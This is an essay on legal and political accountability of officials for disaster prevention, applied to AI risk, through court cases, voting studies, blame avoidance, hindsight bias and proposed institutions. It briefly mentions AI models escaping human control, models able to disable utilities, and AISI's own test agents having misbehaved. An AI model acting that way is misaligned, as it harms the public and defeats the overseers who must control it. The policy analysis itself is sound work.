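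The Court also condemned the criminal proceedings that followed, in which a Turkish court convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties and gave each a suspended fine of about €10, without considering their responsibility for the deaths. The ruling puts more pressure on states to hold individuals to account than almost any other rule, because it means a government may breach the Convention if it fails to properly prosecute officials who fully realise a danger and disregard their powers to prevent it.

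Like the standard for military commanders, "ought to have known" covers officials who chose not to ask, but it doesn't require them to guarantee safety. The test comes from *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), in which a teacher obsessed with a pupil had shot the boy and killed his father. The family lost because the police had not had enough evidence beforehand that lives were at immediate risk.

The Court also gives governments considerable leeway, which it calls a "margin of appreciation", in choosing how to reduce a danger. This leeway is wider for natural hazards than for dangerous activities that people run and regulate. Even so, Russia lost a case in 2008 over mudslides in the Caucasus because officials had ignored repeated requests to repair a dam and set up a warning system.

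Claimants can bring such cases in British courts under the Human Rights Act 1998. The husband in the invented case would have a better chance there than in America, because a test result showing that a model can disable a named utility is rather like the report on the rubbish tip. But the Court's second question would be an obstacle for him, because British ministers can't stop a model's release, though they can warn a water company. A warning that AI might escape human control would be much harder to use, because it comes with the caveat that the risk is highly uncertain, and nobody can say that the danger is immediate.

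A climate case suggests that the Court might still consider slower dangers. In April 2024 it ruled for an association of older Swiss women who complained that Switzerland had done too little about global warming. The judges relied on the right to private and family life, not Article 2, and left the choice of measures largely to the government. But they found Switzerland's legal framework inadequate, partly because it set no proper limit on emissions. They could draw on an unusually strong scientific consensus about climate change, and no such consensus exists about loss of control of AI. The EU has not joined the Convention, so nobody can bring a case before the Court against the Commission for ignoring an alert about a model.

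### French ministers and contaminated blood

In the cases so far, the state would have paid. In 1999, France went further and tried a former prime minister, Laurent Fabius, and two of his ministers, Georgina Dufoix and Edmond Hervé, for manslaughter and causing injury through negligence.

In early 1985 an American company, Abbott, had a test that could detect HIV antibodies in donated blood. Its French rival, the Pasteur Institute's commercial arm, was still preparing its own. In May, an adviser to Fabius chaired a meeting whose minutes recorded a request to delay approval of the American test further. Fabius said he had not known of this. In June he announced that all donations would have to be tested. The rule took effect in August, and in the months before then patients received infected blood.

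Dufoix had already said in 1991 that she felt deeply responsible but not guilty, and many French people saw the remark as evasive. She had a point legally, since a minister can be responsible for protecting patients without having committed a crime.

The case went to the Court of Justice of the Republic, which tries ministers for crimes in office and consists of three professional judges and 12 members of parliament. In March 1999 it acquitted Fabius and Dufoix and found that Fabius had, if anything, speeded up testing. It convicted Hervé, the junior health minister, of negligence in the cases of two victims but imposed no penalty, partly because years of public accusation had denied him the presumption of innocence.

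Below the ministers, Michel Garretta, who had run the national blood transfusion centre and let it keep distributing contaminated products, received a four-year prison sentence in 1992. But in 2003 France's highest court ended the case against about 30 other people, including ministerial advisers and doctors. The court that tried the ministers had most of the documents and 14 years to study them, yet it convicted only one minister, and of very little. Victims thought politicians were protecting their own, which is hard to rule out given who the judges were, although the prosecutor had also asked for acquittals.

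### What the L'Aquila experts were accused of

Journalists often reported that Italy had convicted scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. That was not the charge.

Small tremors had shaken the Italian city of L'Aquila for months, and a local technician was alarming people with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March 2009, the national Civil Protection Department brought a commission of experts to the city. In a phone call that police recorded, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, had described the meeting as a media operation to reassure the public.

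Shortly before the meeting, his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that the tremors posed no danger. He wrongly claimed that scientists regarded the situation as favourable because the earth was releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested having a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local one. Six days later, an earthquake killed 309 people.

Many families in L'Aquila used to sleep outdoors after a strong tremor. Prosecutors accused De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of assessing the danger superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information, so that some people stayed in bed on the night of the earthquake and died. The charges covered only victims who, according to their relatives, had changed their behaviour because of these assurances.

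In October 2012 a judge convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014, finding that the reassuring message had come from De Bernardinis and that the experts were not criminally responsible for it. The court gave him a suspended two-year sentence. Italy's highest court upheld both results in 2015, and nobody went to prison.

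The final outcome is easier to defend than the original one. An official who tells people they are safe because he has misunderstood the science has done something specific that they may rely on. The experts' fault, if any, was not correcting him, and six years in prison was far too much for that. The prosecution also did harm, because the commission's president, the physicist Luciano Maiani, and other members resigned after the convictions. Maiani resigned because he thought that experts could no longer give the state calm professional advice.

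### Can anyone sue an American official personally?

A person injured by a federal employee can in principle sue either the employee or the government (Congressional Research Service, 2019), but several immunities protect the employee.

- **Negligence.** Under a 1988 law, the government takes the employee's place as defendant if the employee was acting within the scope of the job. If the discretionary function exception then defeats the claim, the victim can't go back and sue the employee.
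- **Constitutional violations.** The Supreme Court allows very few suits for damages against federal officials. In those it does allow, officials have qualified immunity unless they broke a clearly established rule. The agent who led the raid on the wrong house in Atlanta had this protection.
- **The president.** Since 1982, nobody has been able to sue a president for damages over official acts. In 2024 the Supreme Court added absolute immunity from prosecution for the president's core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts.
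- **Military action.** The government itself remains immune from claims arising out of the military's combatant activities in wartime, as Brantingham, Blodger and colleagues (2026), in *The Supreme Court Update*, note. The families of people killed by an autonomous weapon could therefore lose before a court even considered who had approved it.

Other officials don't have general immunity from criminal charges, but no federal law makes it a crime simply to fail to foresee a disaster. In 2021, state prosecutors in Michigan charged nine people after officials let lead contaminate the drinking water of Flint. They included the former governor, who faced misdemeanour charges of neglecting his duty. The cases failed because the prosecutors had used an improper procedure, so no jury considered the main charges.

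### Liability or immunity?

Fairness to victims is the best reason to hold the state liable. If a whole country benefits from a policy, such as letting companies release models quickly, it seems wrong that only a few people should suffer the harm when it goes badly. Judge McKay made this argument about the fallout cases, though he ruled against the victims.

Suits also force governments to disclose documents. The *Allen* trial lasted 13 weeks and produced more than 54,000 pages of exhibits, so the public learned much about the nuclear tests even though the victims eventually lost. The public learns less if the evidence is secret, as it is for the American tests of frontier models, and nothing if a judge dismisses the case at the start.

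The threat of a lawsuit gives a US agency less incentive to act than it gives a company, because a company pays from its own money, while a central Treasury fund pays most judgments against the US government. An agency could lose a large case without giving up any of its budget, and the official who ignored a warning might have left years before.

The separation of powers is a serious argument for immunity. Voters can reasonably expect elected politicians to decide whether to delay a model that might help hackers but might also help hospitals. A judge who heard only from injured people would see the harms of releasing the model much more clearly than the benefits. But this argument justifies immunity only when an official actually made a decision. If the director in the invented case forgot about the test result, there was no political judgment for a court to respect.

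Defenders of immunity also worry that officials afraid of liability would restrict safe models in case one turned out to be dangerous. Officials might even avoid testing models, since knowing about a danger could make them liable. Holding them liable for what they ought to have known reduces that temptation, though it can't remove it. But American agencies and the European Commission already face less legal risk from doing nothing than from restricting a model, because a developer can take a case further than a victim of inaction can.

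The resignations in Italy support the worry that the threat of prosecution will deter people from advising governments, and that seems a decisive reason not to prosecute advisers for honest mistakes. The worry applies much less to making the state pay when an official breaks a specific duty, because the adviser risks nothing and nobody has to second-guess a policy.

For the worst risks, any payment would come too late and be too small. Before anyone is hurt, an American court can order an agency to take action it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. But in 2004 the Supreme Court limited such orders to discrete actions that the law requires the agency to take, and the person suing must show a personal stake. If a statute required a warning within 72 hours, a water company that somehow learned of the test could ask a judge to enforce that requirement. A general duty to promote security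 would give the judge no specific action to order.

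## Why are officials seldom blamed for neglecting prevention?

Courts rarely order officials to prevent a disaster, so most of the pressure to do so has to come from voters, journalists and the officials' own superiors. All of them are much more likely to notice a disaster that happens than one that is prevented. In most years the disaster doesn't come, so an official who neglected a precaution escapes blame, while one who took it may face complaints about the cost.

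### Voters and disaster spending

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national swings, so in effect they tested whether the president's party did better in a county when it received more money than usual.

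Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, had no measurable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

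The neglect was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage:

1. A 1 per cent increase in preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105 per cent.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so the increase saved about $49 million. It cost about $6.7 million, which works out at $7.37 saved per dollar.
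3. A flood wall lasts longer than one term. Adding the later savings, with allowances for interest and wear, roughly doubles the figure.

This return is an average, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. But even a third of that return would have justified spending more.

The study also tested several explanations for voters' indifference. Voters didn't forget older spending, because relief in the year before an election won about as many votes as relief over three years. They ignored preparedness projects even when a president had started and finished them within one term. Their response seemed to depend on who received the money. Payments to individuals won votes, but relief to local governments for work such as clearing debris did not, and hardly any preparedness money goes to individuals.

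Later research disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and only 20 per cent wanted the reverse. People also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending more on relief. To check whether people also vote for prevention, they looked at state referendums on disaster prevention since 1990. Voters approved 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of similar referendums on all subjects, though there were only 11 on prevention.

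The two studies can be reconciled, because everyone in the survey was told what the governor had done, whereas few voters in a real election hear about a stronger flood wall. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. Politicians who believe this may not publicise prevention, and then voters can't reward it.

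Information about the benefits of preparedness seems to increase public support for it. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. People who first read that better preparation could have greatly reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina gave about $5 million more to preparedness. Having lived through a disaster made no clear difference, so a first AI disaster may not teach voters the value of precautions.

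Better-informed voters might not solve the problem. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters are fully rational but don't know politicians' motives. They know that the government spends too little on prevention, yet they would punish a politician who spent more, because the spending might serve the politician's interests rather than theirs. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues count against this theory, since respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. Still, a minister who restricted AI models could easily be suspected of protecting a favoured company.

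These studies are about storms, floods and epidemics, which voters have seen before. Prevention in AI mostly means tests, rules and delays rather than grants to counties, so there is no reason to expect the same vote figures. But harm averted in AI is probably also invisible to voters. If a government persuades a company to fix a model that could have shut down a water utility, the utility's customers notice no change and have no reason to credit anyone.

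### When waiting is the safer choice

An invented example shows how an official's interests can differ from everyone else's. Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year. Over a four-year term, the chance is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. The disaster would cost society 100 units, and trying to prevent it would cost 1. Doing nothing therefore has an expected cost of about 7.8 units, so prevention is worthwhile even if it has only a one-in-seven chance of working.

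Now suppose the official responsible thinks only about his own standing, and that prevention would work. He loses 1 unit of standing if he acts and the danger turns out not to have been real. He loses 5 if he doesn't act and the disaster happens. Call the chance of disaster *p*, the penalty for a false alarm *F* and the penalty for a missed disaster *M*. Acting is in his interest only if

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

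With these numbers, it is in the official's own interest to act only when the chance is above 1 ÷ 6, or 16.7 per cent. Society should want him to act whenever it is above 1 per cent. At any chance between the two, including 7.8 per cent, he protects himself by not acting, which leaves society exposed.

| Change to the example | Threshold for acting | Does he act at 7.8%? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | No |
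| Colleagues share the blame, so a missed disaster costs him 2.5 | 28.6% | No |
| A missed disaster costs him 12 | 7.7% | Yes, just |
| A false alarm costs him 0.4 | 7.4% | Yes |

Reducing the consequences of false alarms works as well as punishing failure much more harshly, and it doesn't require waiting for a disaster. Time in office also matters, because an official who expects to leave after two years has only about a 4 per cent chance of facing a disaster in that time.

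The example also assumes that when prevention works, people realise it was needed. If they can't tell, the official loses 1 unit whenever he acts, and the threshold rises to *F* ÷ *M*, or 20 per cent.

The problem gets worse as the possible disaster gets bigger. If the disaster would do 10,000 units of damage to society instead of 100, society should want prevention at a chance of one in 10,000. The official's threshold stays the same, because he would still lose only his job. Nobody can calculate *p* for loss of control of AI, so an official who would rather wait can usually find an expert whose estimate is low enough to justify waiting.

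Real officials often care about more than their reputations, and some would act on a 1 per cent chance because it was the right thing to do. The example shows only that acting would go against their own interests.

### Avoiding blame

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. Politicians respond by keeping awkward subjects off the agenda, passing decisions to someone else, finding a scapegoat or joining the popular side.

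Fear of blame sometimes leads officials to invest in prevention. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security because politicians knew that voters would not forgive a second attack of the same kind. Healy and Malhotra suggest that this spending was perhaps excessive. Governments could similarly take too few precautions with AI before the first catastrophe, then too many against the specific danger that caused it.

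Christopher Hood, a scholar of public administration, sorts the ways of avoiding blame into three groups in *The Blame Game*:

- **Presentational strategies** manage the story. An official can play down the harm, change the subject or keep quiet until the news moves on.
- **Agency strategies** delegate the duty, or divide it among so many people that blame is hard to place.
- **Policy strategies** leave no one exposed. An official can follow a fixed procedure instead of using judgment, or choose a policy under which nobody in government has to decide.

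Governments' handling of AI includes examples of all three strategies. Narayan's refusal to give "a running commentary" on which companies had let AISI test their models was presentational. Several American agencies share the review of frontier models, which has the effect of an agency strategy and creates a problem of many hands. Voluntary testing works like a policy strategy, because if a company releases a dangerous model, no official approved it. None of this proves that officials meant to avoid blame, but blame is just as hard to place when they had a good reason for the arrangement.

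Hood thinks blame games can do some good, because arguing over who was at fault can help establish who was responsible. *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, by Hood, Jennings and colleagues, examines how officeholders responded to failures of the school exam systems in Scotland in 2000 and England in 2002. The responses only loosely fitted the sequence the researchers expected, in which officeholders start with denial and accept responsibility only late.

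Denial may not even be the best tactic. In the experiments reported in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, Miller and Reeves found that leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis fared better than those who deflected it, because people thought more highly of their leadership. This supports Dennis Thompson's complaint that saying "I accept full responsibility" does a leader little harm. It also gives a committee reason to keep questioning a minister who has said it.

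### The swine flu programme

The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows the risks of acting on a warning. In February, a 19-year-old soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu virus that resembled the one experts then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that it had infected about 200 others at the base. David Sencer, who ran what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recommended vaccinating the whole country. In his memo, he warned of a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu but gave no probability. He argued that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths.

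President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March, and vaccinations began in October. More than 40 million people received the vaccine in about ten weeks, but the pandemic never came. Doctors began reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The government suspended the programme in December and later paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation. In February 1977 the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, removed Sencer, who had run the agency for almost 11 years.

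Few of the officials who failed to act before the disasters at NASA, Fukushima or Boeing faced consequences as clear as Sencer's. But Sencer was criticised for more than being wrong about the pandemic. Califano commissioned a study from Richard Neustadt, a political scientist, and Harvey Fineberg, a doctor, who criticised officials for treating the decision to make a vaccine and the decision to give it to everyone as one. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus spread. Sencer's answer, a serious one, was that flu might spread faster than anyone could vaccinate people.

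The case also shows that people judge harm from action differently from harm from inaction. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about an imaginary vaccine for a disease that killed children. Many said they would refuse it even when its side effects would kill fewer children than the disease. Officials can therefore expect more blame for a death caused by a vaccine they ordered than for a death that a vaccine they didn't order might have prevented.

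Swine flu is a fair comparison for a drastic step on AI, such as banning a whole class of models, which would do large and obvious harm if the danger proved imaginary. The comparison doesn't suit a smaller step such as phoning a water company about a test result, because a false alarm would waste only an afternoon.

### The year-2000 bug

Successful prevention can also make the danger look exaggerated. Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Banks, power companies and governments spent years finding and correcting the faults, at a cost of roughly $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been a hoax or that consultants had exaggerated it for money.

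The Y2K bug caused real failures. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, a computer that had not been properly corrected miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results. For a few hours, the Pentagon could not process images from some of its spy satellites.

Sceptics of the spending on year 2000 software repairs could reasonably point out that Italy and several other countries prepared much less than the United States or Britain and also avoided widespread failures. Those countries may have depended less on old software, or benefited from repairs that other countries had paid for. Even so, the comparison suggests that some of the American and British spending was unnecessary. Nobody can say how much, because we don't know what would have happened without the repairs.

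Officials had unusual advantages in dealing with the Year 2000 bug. They knew its cause and the exact date, and engineers could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward. Representative Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee, graded federal agencies on their progress, so agency heads had to answer for slow preparation while there was still time to speed up.

AI risk has no fixed date like 1 January 2000, so a minister who delayed a model could not point to a day when everyone would know whether she had been right. She should expect even less credit than the people who fixed the Y2K bug. A committee that wanted to grade agencies on AI risk, as Representative Stephen Horn graded them on Y2K, would first have to decide what counted as progress.

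### Judging a decision after the result

People who know how an event turned out tend to think the outcome was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. He gave students an account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. On average, students who weren't told the outcome put the chance of a British victory at 34 per cent, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they couldn't ignore it.

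A 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski more closely resembles the work of a court or committee. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a bridge, and 24 per cent thought it should. Others learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57 per cent of them thought the city had been negligent.

A related mistake is outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people think worse of a decision if it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the decision-maker knew. In one scenario, a surgeon operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. Participants rated the decision lower when the man died than when he lived, although the odds were the same. Many of them agreed that the result should not affect their judgment.

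Both biases make people harsher after a disaster, but outcome bias also favours careless officials when no disaster happens, which helps explain why they so often escape blame. In the invented example, a careless official has a 92 per cent chance of finishing the term without a disaster. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found in 2008 that outcome bias can favour managers even after a near miss. They asked people, including NASA staff, to assess the manager of an imaginary space mission that had a serious problem. When the mission survived by luck, participants rated him about as highly as when it simply succeeded, and higher than when it failed.

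These experiments used short written cases with no real careers at stake, so the exact figures mean little outside them. But the biases have appeared in so many settings that they very probably affect judgments about AI too. Services Australia, for example, based its low rating of the Medicare breach on the outcome.

Hindsight bias also gives officials a defence. They can accuse any critic of judging with hindsight, and sometimes they will be right. Critics can best answer this defence with a record made at the time.

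### Does it help to judge the process?

If outcomes are misleading, it seems sensible to judge officials by how they reached a decision. Psychologists have compared this approach, called process accountability, with outcome accountability for several decades, and early findings favoured process accountability.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students put marketing money into one of two beers, told them it had sold badly, and asked them to divide more money between the two. Students who expected to be judged on how they decided (process accountability) put less into the failing beer than those who expected to be judged on results (outcome accountability). In 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that process accountability made people's estimates of probability more accurate, while outcome accountability did not help and could make them worse. This is likely because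 people who worry about results become tense or defend their earlier decisions instead of considering the evidence.

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability in 1999 and concluded that accountability improves thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves. Their audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how they reached their view. People also must not know what the audience wants to hear, or they will tend to say it. If they learn of the audience only after committing themselves, they mostly look for ways to justify what they did.

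American officials who handle AI risk don't meet the condition of not knowing what their audience wants, because the president they answer to has made it clear that he doesn't want to hold companies back. Hearings after a disaster come too late to meet the condition about timing.

Tetlock later found more support for outcome accountability. In a study published in 2017, Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned more than a thousand people to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament forecasting political and economic events around the world. Those judged on accuracy forecast more accurately than those judged on their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people judged on their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, which helped others to forecast. Combining the two produced more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better sharing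 than outcome accountability alone.

Differences between the tournament and the earlier experiments probably explain the result. Forecasters in the tournament answered many questions and soon learned whether they had been right, so luck evened out and they could improve. A minister deciding about a catastrophic risk may face at most one such outcome in a career, so people can usually judge only how the minister made the decision.

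Process accountability can also become a paperwork exercise. NASA's managers mostly followed their procedures before the *Challenger* disaster, so an oversight body that checked only for compliance would have found little wrong. To find the problem, it would have had to ask whether the procedures still made sense.

Officials who deal with AI make some smaller predictions that others can score within months. For example, AISI estimated how fast AI was improving at hacking, and the estimate turned out to be too low. If an official had to write down, before each new model's release, what he expected it to be able to do and how sure he was, a committee would have a dozen results to examine within a couple of years. Those results would show whether his confidence deserved much weight, though not whether he was right about a catastrophe.

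## What arrangements would make responsibility clearer?

If officials write down what they expect a model to do, a committee can later check whether they were right, but few officials will do this unless a rule requires it. Most proposals for making governments more accountable for AI risk are similar rules that would name the official responsible for a risk, make officials answer warnings, punish them for hiding what they knew, or send independent investigators to each incident. Several bills in Congress would also let an official stop a dangerous model, so officials could no longer excuse inaction by saying that nobody had the power to act.

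### A government chief risk officer

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a report by the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, proposed creating a Government Chief Risk Officer. According to the committee's notice on the public-sector news service Wired-Gov, the officer would run an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, which would produce independent analysis of the country's readiness.

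The Future of Humanity Institute (2021), an Oxford research centre that has since closed, proposed a more powerful chief risk officer, who would be the "single point of accountability" for managing extreme risks across government, including those from AI. Eight units inside departments would manage these risks from day to day.

The two officers would have quite different jobs. The Lords' officer would be something like an auditor, who could report that the health department had not prepared for a pandemic. The institute's officer would have to answer for that failure without running the department.

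Senior civil servants disliked the idea of a government chief risk officer. Alex Chisholm, then the civil service's chief operating officer, told MPs that the post could blur accountability and encourage permanent secretaries to shift responsibility to someone else, according to Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role*. Chris Wormald, another permanent secretary, doubted that any one person could do the job. The MPs still recommended creating it. Ministers agreed with "the spirit" of the Lords' report in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), but they did not create the post. They later appointed a head of resilience inside the Cabinet Office instead.

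Chisholm's objection to the institute's version is a good one, because a permanent secretary could say that extreme risks were now someone else's responsibility. The objection is much weaker against the Lords' version, since nobody blames the National Audit Office for the waste it discovers.

An officer who can only report can still be ignored. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, warned in 2004 that the bank was growing too fast. He soon lost his job, though the bank denied that his warnings were the reason, and in 2008 HBOS needed a rescue. A government's chief risk officer would need a fixed term and a right to report directly to Parliament, so that a prime minister could not simply dismiss the officer over an unwelcome warning.

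### Banks that have to name the person responsible

After the 2008 crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by pointing to collective decisions, and that some had avoided learning things they might be punished for knowing. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. It works like this:

1. The regulators must approve each senior manager before he or she takes the job.
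2. The bank gives the regulators a statement of what each manager is responsible for, and a map showing how the responsibilities fit together.
3. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators look up who was responsible for that part of the business.
4. They can fine or ban that manager if they show that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

The original law would have reversed the burden of proof by requiring managers to show that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament dropped this requirement before it was applied to anyone.

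One of the few penalties followed a technology failure. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many people could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Five years later, a regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the bank's main supplier was ready. Officials who rely on an AI company's assurance that its model is safe are in a similar position, but no regulator can fine them for failing to check it.

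The evidence that the regime works is encouraging but weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95 per cent of firms said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Nobody can compare these firms with similar British banks outside the regime, and penalties have been too rare to show whether fear of them changed behaviour. In 2025 the Treasury proposed simplifying the regime because of its cost to firms.

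Critics worry that naming an owner would create scapegoats. A government could make a junior minister the AI risk owner, deny her the money and legal powers to reduce the risk, and dismiss her after a disaster. The bank regime partly answers this worry by judging managers only on whether they took reasonable steps within their own responsibilities. Under that test, people could blame Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, for failing to warn a water company, but not for failing to stop a release he has no legal power to stop. A fair statement of responsibilities should therefore list the owner's powers alongside the duties, and let the owner object in writing if the powers are too limited.

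Copying the regime into government would also require a substitute for the bank regulators. The simplest option might be to extend the accounting officer's duty, so that the Public Accounts Committee could question permanent secretaries about a short list of named risks as well as about money.

### A deadline for replying

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to make them. Federal law gives its recommendations some force by requiring the secretary of transportation to reply in writing within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all of a recommendation, part of it or none, with a timetable for what it accepts and reasons for what it refuses. The replies are public, and the secretary reports on them to Congress every year.

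By the NTSB's own count, recipients of its recommendations, who include companies and states as well as federal agencies, have acted acceptably on about four in five. It is unclear how much the duty to reply contributed to this, because the board also has a good reputation and most of its recommendations follow a crash that people remember. Recommendations that officials eventually accept can still take decades to carry out. The board first called for automatic systems to stop trains in 1970. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

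England and Wales have a weaker version. A coroner who thinks others could die in the same way can write to anyone who might prevent those deaths, including a minister, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. The law sets no penalty for ignoring the letter.

A similar duty for AI would require a minister to answer a formal warning from AISI or its American counterpart. A ninety-day deadline would be too long for a model due out in three weeks, so the deadline would have to depend on how urgent the danger is, perhaps 48 hours for an imminent release and a month for a general concern about safety techniques.

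Officials would probably object that they would have to answer too many warnings. Testers who want to protect themselves might send one about everything, and the minister's staff would write replies that committed her to nothing. Process accountability can turn into paperwork this way. The NTSB avoids much of the problem because only its board can issue a recommendation, and the board has to defend each one. If only AISI's director could trigger the deadline, and had to sign the warning, the minister should receive only a few a year.

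### A duty of candour

Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill, commonly called the Hillsborough Law, resulted from a police cover-up. In 1989, 97 Liverpool football fans were fatally injured in a crush at Hillsborough stadium in Sheffield, and the police blamed the fans for mistakes the police had made.

Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* describes a bill that would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations. Breaching this duty would be a crime, as would misleading the public. The bill would also replace the common-law offence of misconduct in public office with two new offences, and it would pay for bereaved families' lawyers at inquests that involve a public authority. When ministers introduced the bill in 2025, the maximum sentence for breaching the duty of candour or misleading the public was two years in prison.

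One of the new misconduct offences covers officials who breach a duty to prevent death or serious injury, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in the original bill. To convict a minister who ignored a warning about AI, a prosecutor would have to show that she had such a duty, and a general brief for AI policy probably isn't enough. A later statute that specified what a minister must do with such a warning could make the offence much easier to apply.

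The bill stalled for months over the intelligence services. After pressure from the families, ministers agreed that the duty would cover the services, with a "secure process" for disclosing secrets, according to WSOC-TV's *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*. Like other authorities, the services will have to tell an inquiry when they hold relevant information. But the bill leaves the Official Secrets Act in place, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)* explains, so an official still can't give a newspaper a secret test result.

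The Commons backed the bill in July 2026, in Keir Starmer's last days as prime minister, and it reached the Lords on 16 July, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026). Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham, had campaigned with the Hillsborough families for years, but in the autumn UK Parliament's page for the bill still listed it in the Lords, with no date for it to become law.

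AISI would be covered because it is part of a central government department. A company working under a direct contract with a public authority, such as one that supplied a benefits office with faulty software, would also be covered. A developer that only lets AISI test its model might not be, because it isn't providing the government with a service.

England's health service has had a duty of candour towards patients since 2014, but when the government asked for views in 2024, few respondents thought that hospitals and other providers complied with it properly. The new bill adds criminal penalties for individuals, which may make people take the duty more seriously.

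Officials who fear prosecution for concealing a doubt may also decide never to record one, which would leave an inquiry with little evidence. This danger is greatest where officials are free to choose what they record. If a rule already required a signed reply to every formal warning, an official who failed to write one would be breaking that rule.

### Investigators who don't assign blame

Under international civil aviation rules, accident investigations exist solely to prevent more accidents, so investigators look for causes and do not apportion blame. Police and regulators can run their own inquiries, and American law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions in suits for damages. Pilots and engineers can therefore admit mistakes to the investigators with less fear of the consequences.

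Such investigators can be very critical of governments. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. Within six weeks, the NTSB reported that helicopters and airliners had come worryingly close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in about three years. The FAA had records of these incidents but had not acted on them. Congress could tell from these findings which agency to summon, without the investigators naming a guilty official.

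The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on this model in 2016. The United States has since tried a similar body for hacking, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts. In 2024 it published a scathing report on how Chinese hackers had read American officials' Microsoft email. The board existed only by executive order, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks.

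More than two dozen members of the House of Representatives have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which will use its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to assess what caused an AI incident (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). This may help Congress respond faster. But a caucus is an informal group with no subpoena power, so an AI company or an agency could refuse to show it relevant logs.

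A proper investigator for AI would need a legal right to those logs, staff who could interpret them, and a duty to examine near misses. It would also need to be independent of the testing agency, which might otherwise investigate itself, as AISI did after its own agents misbehaved.

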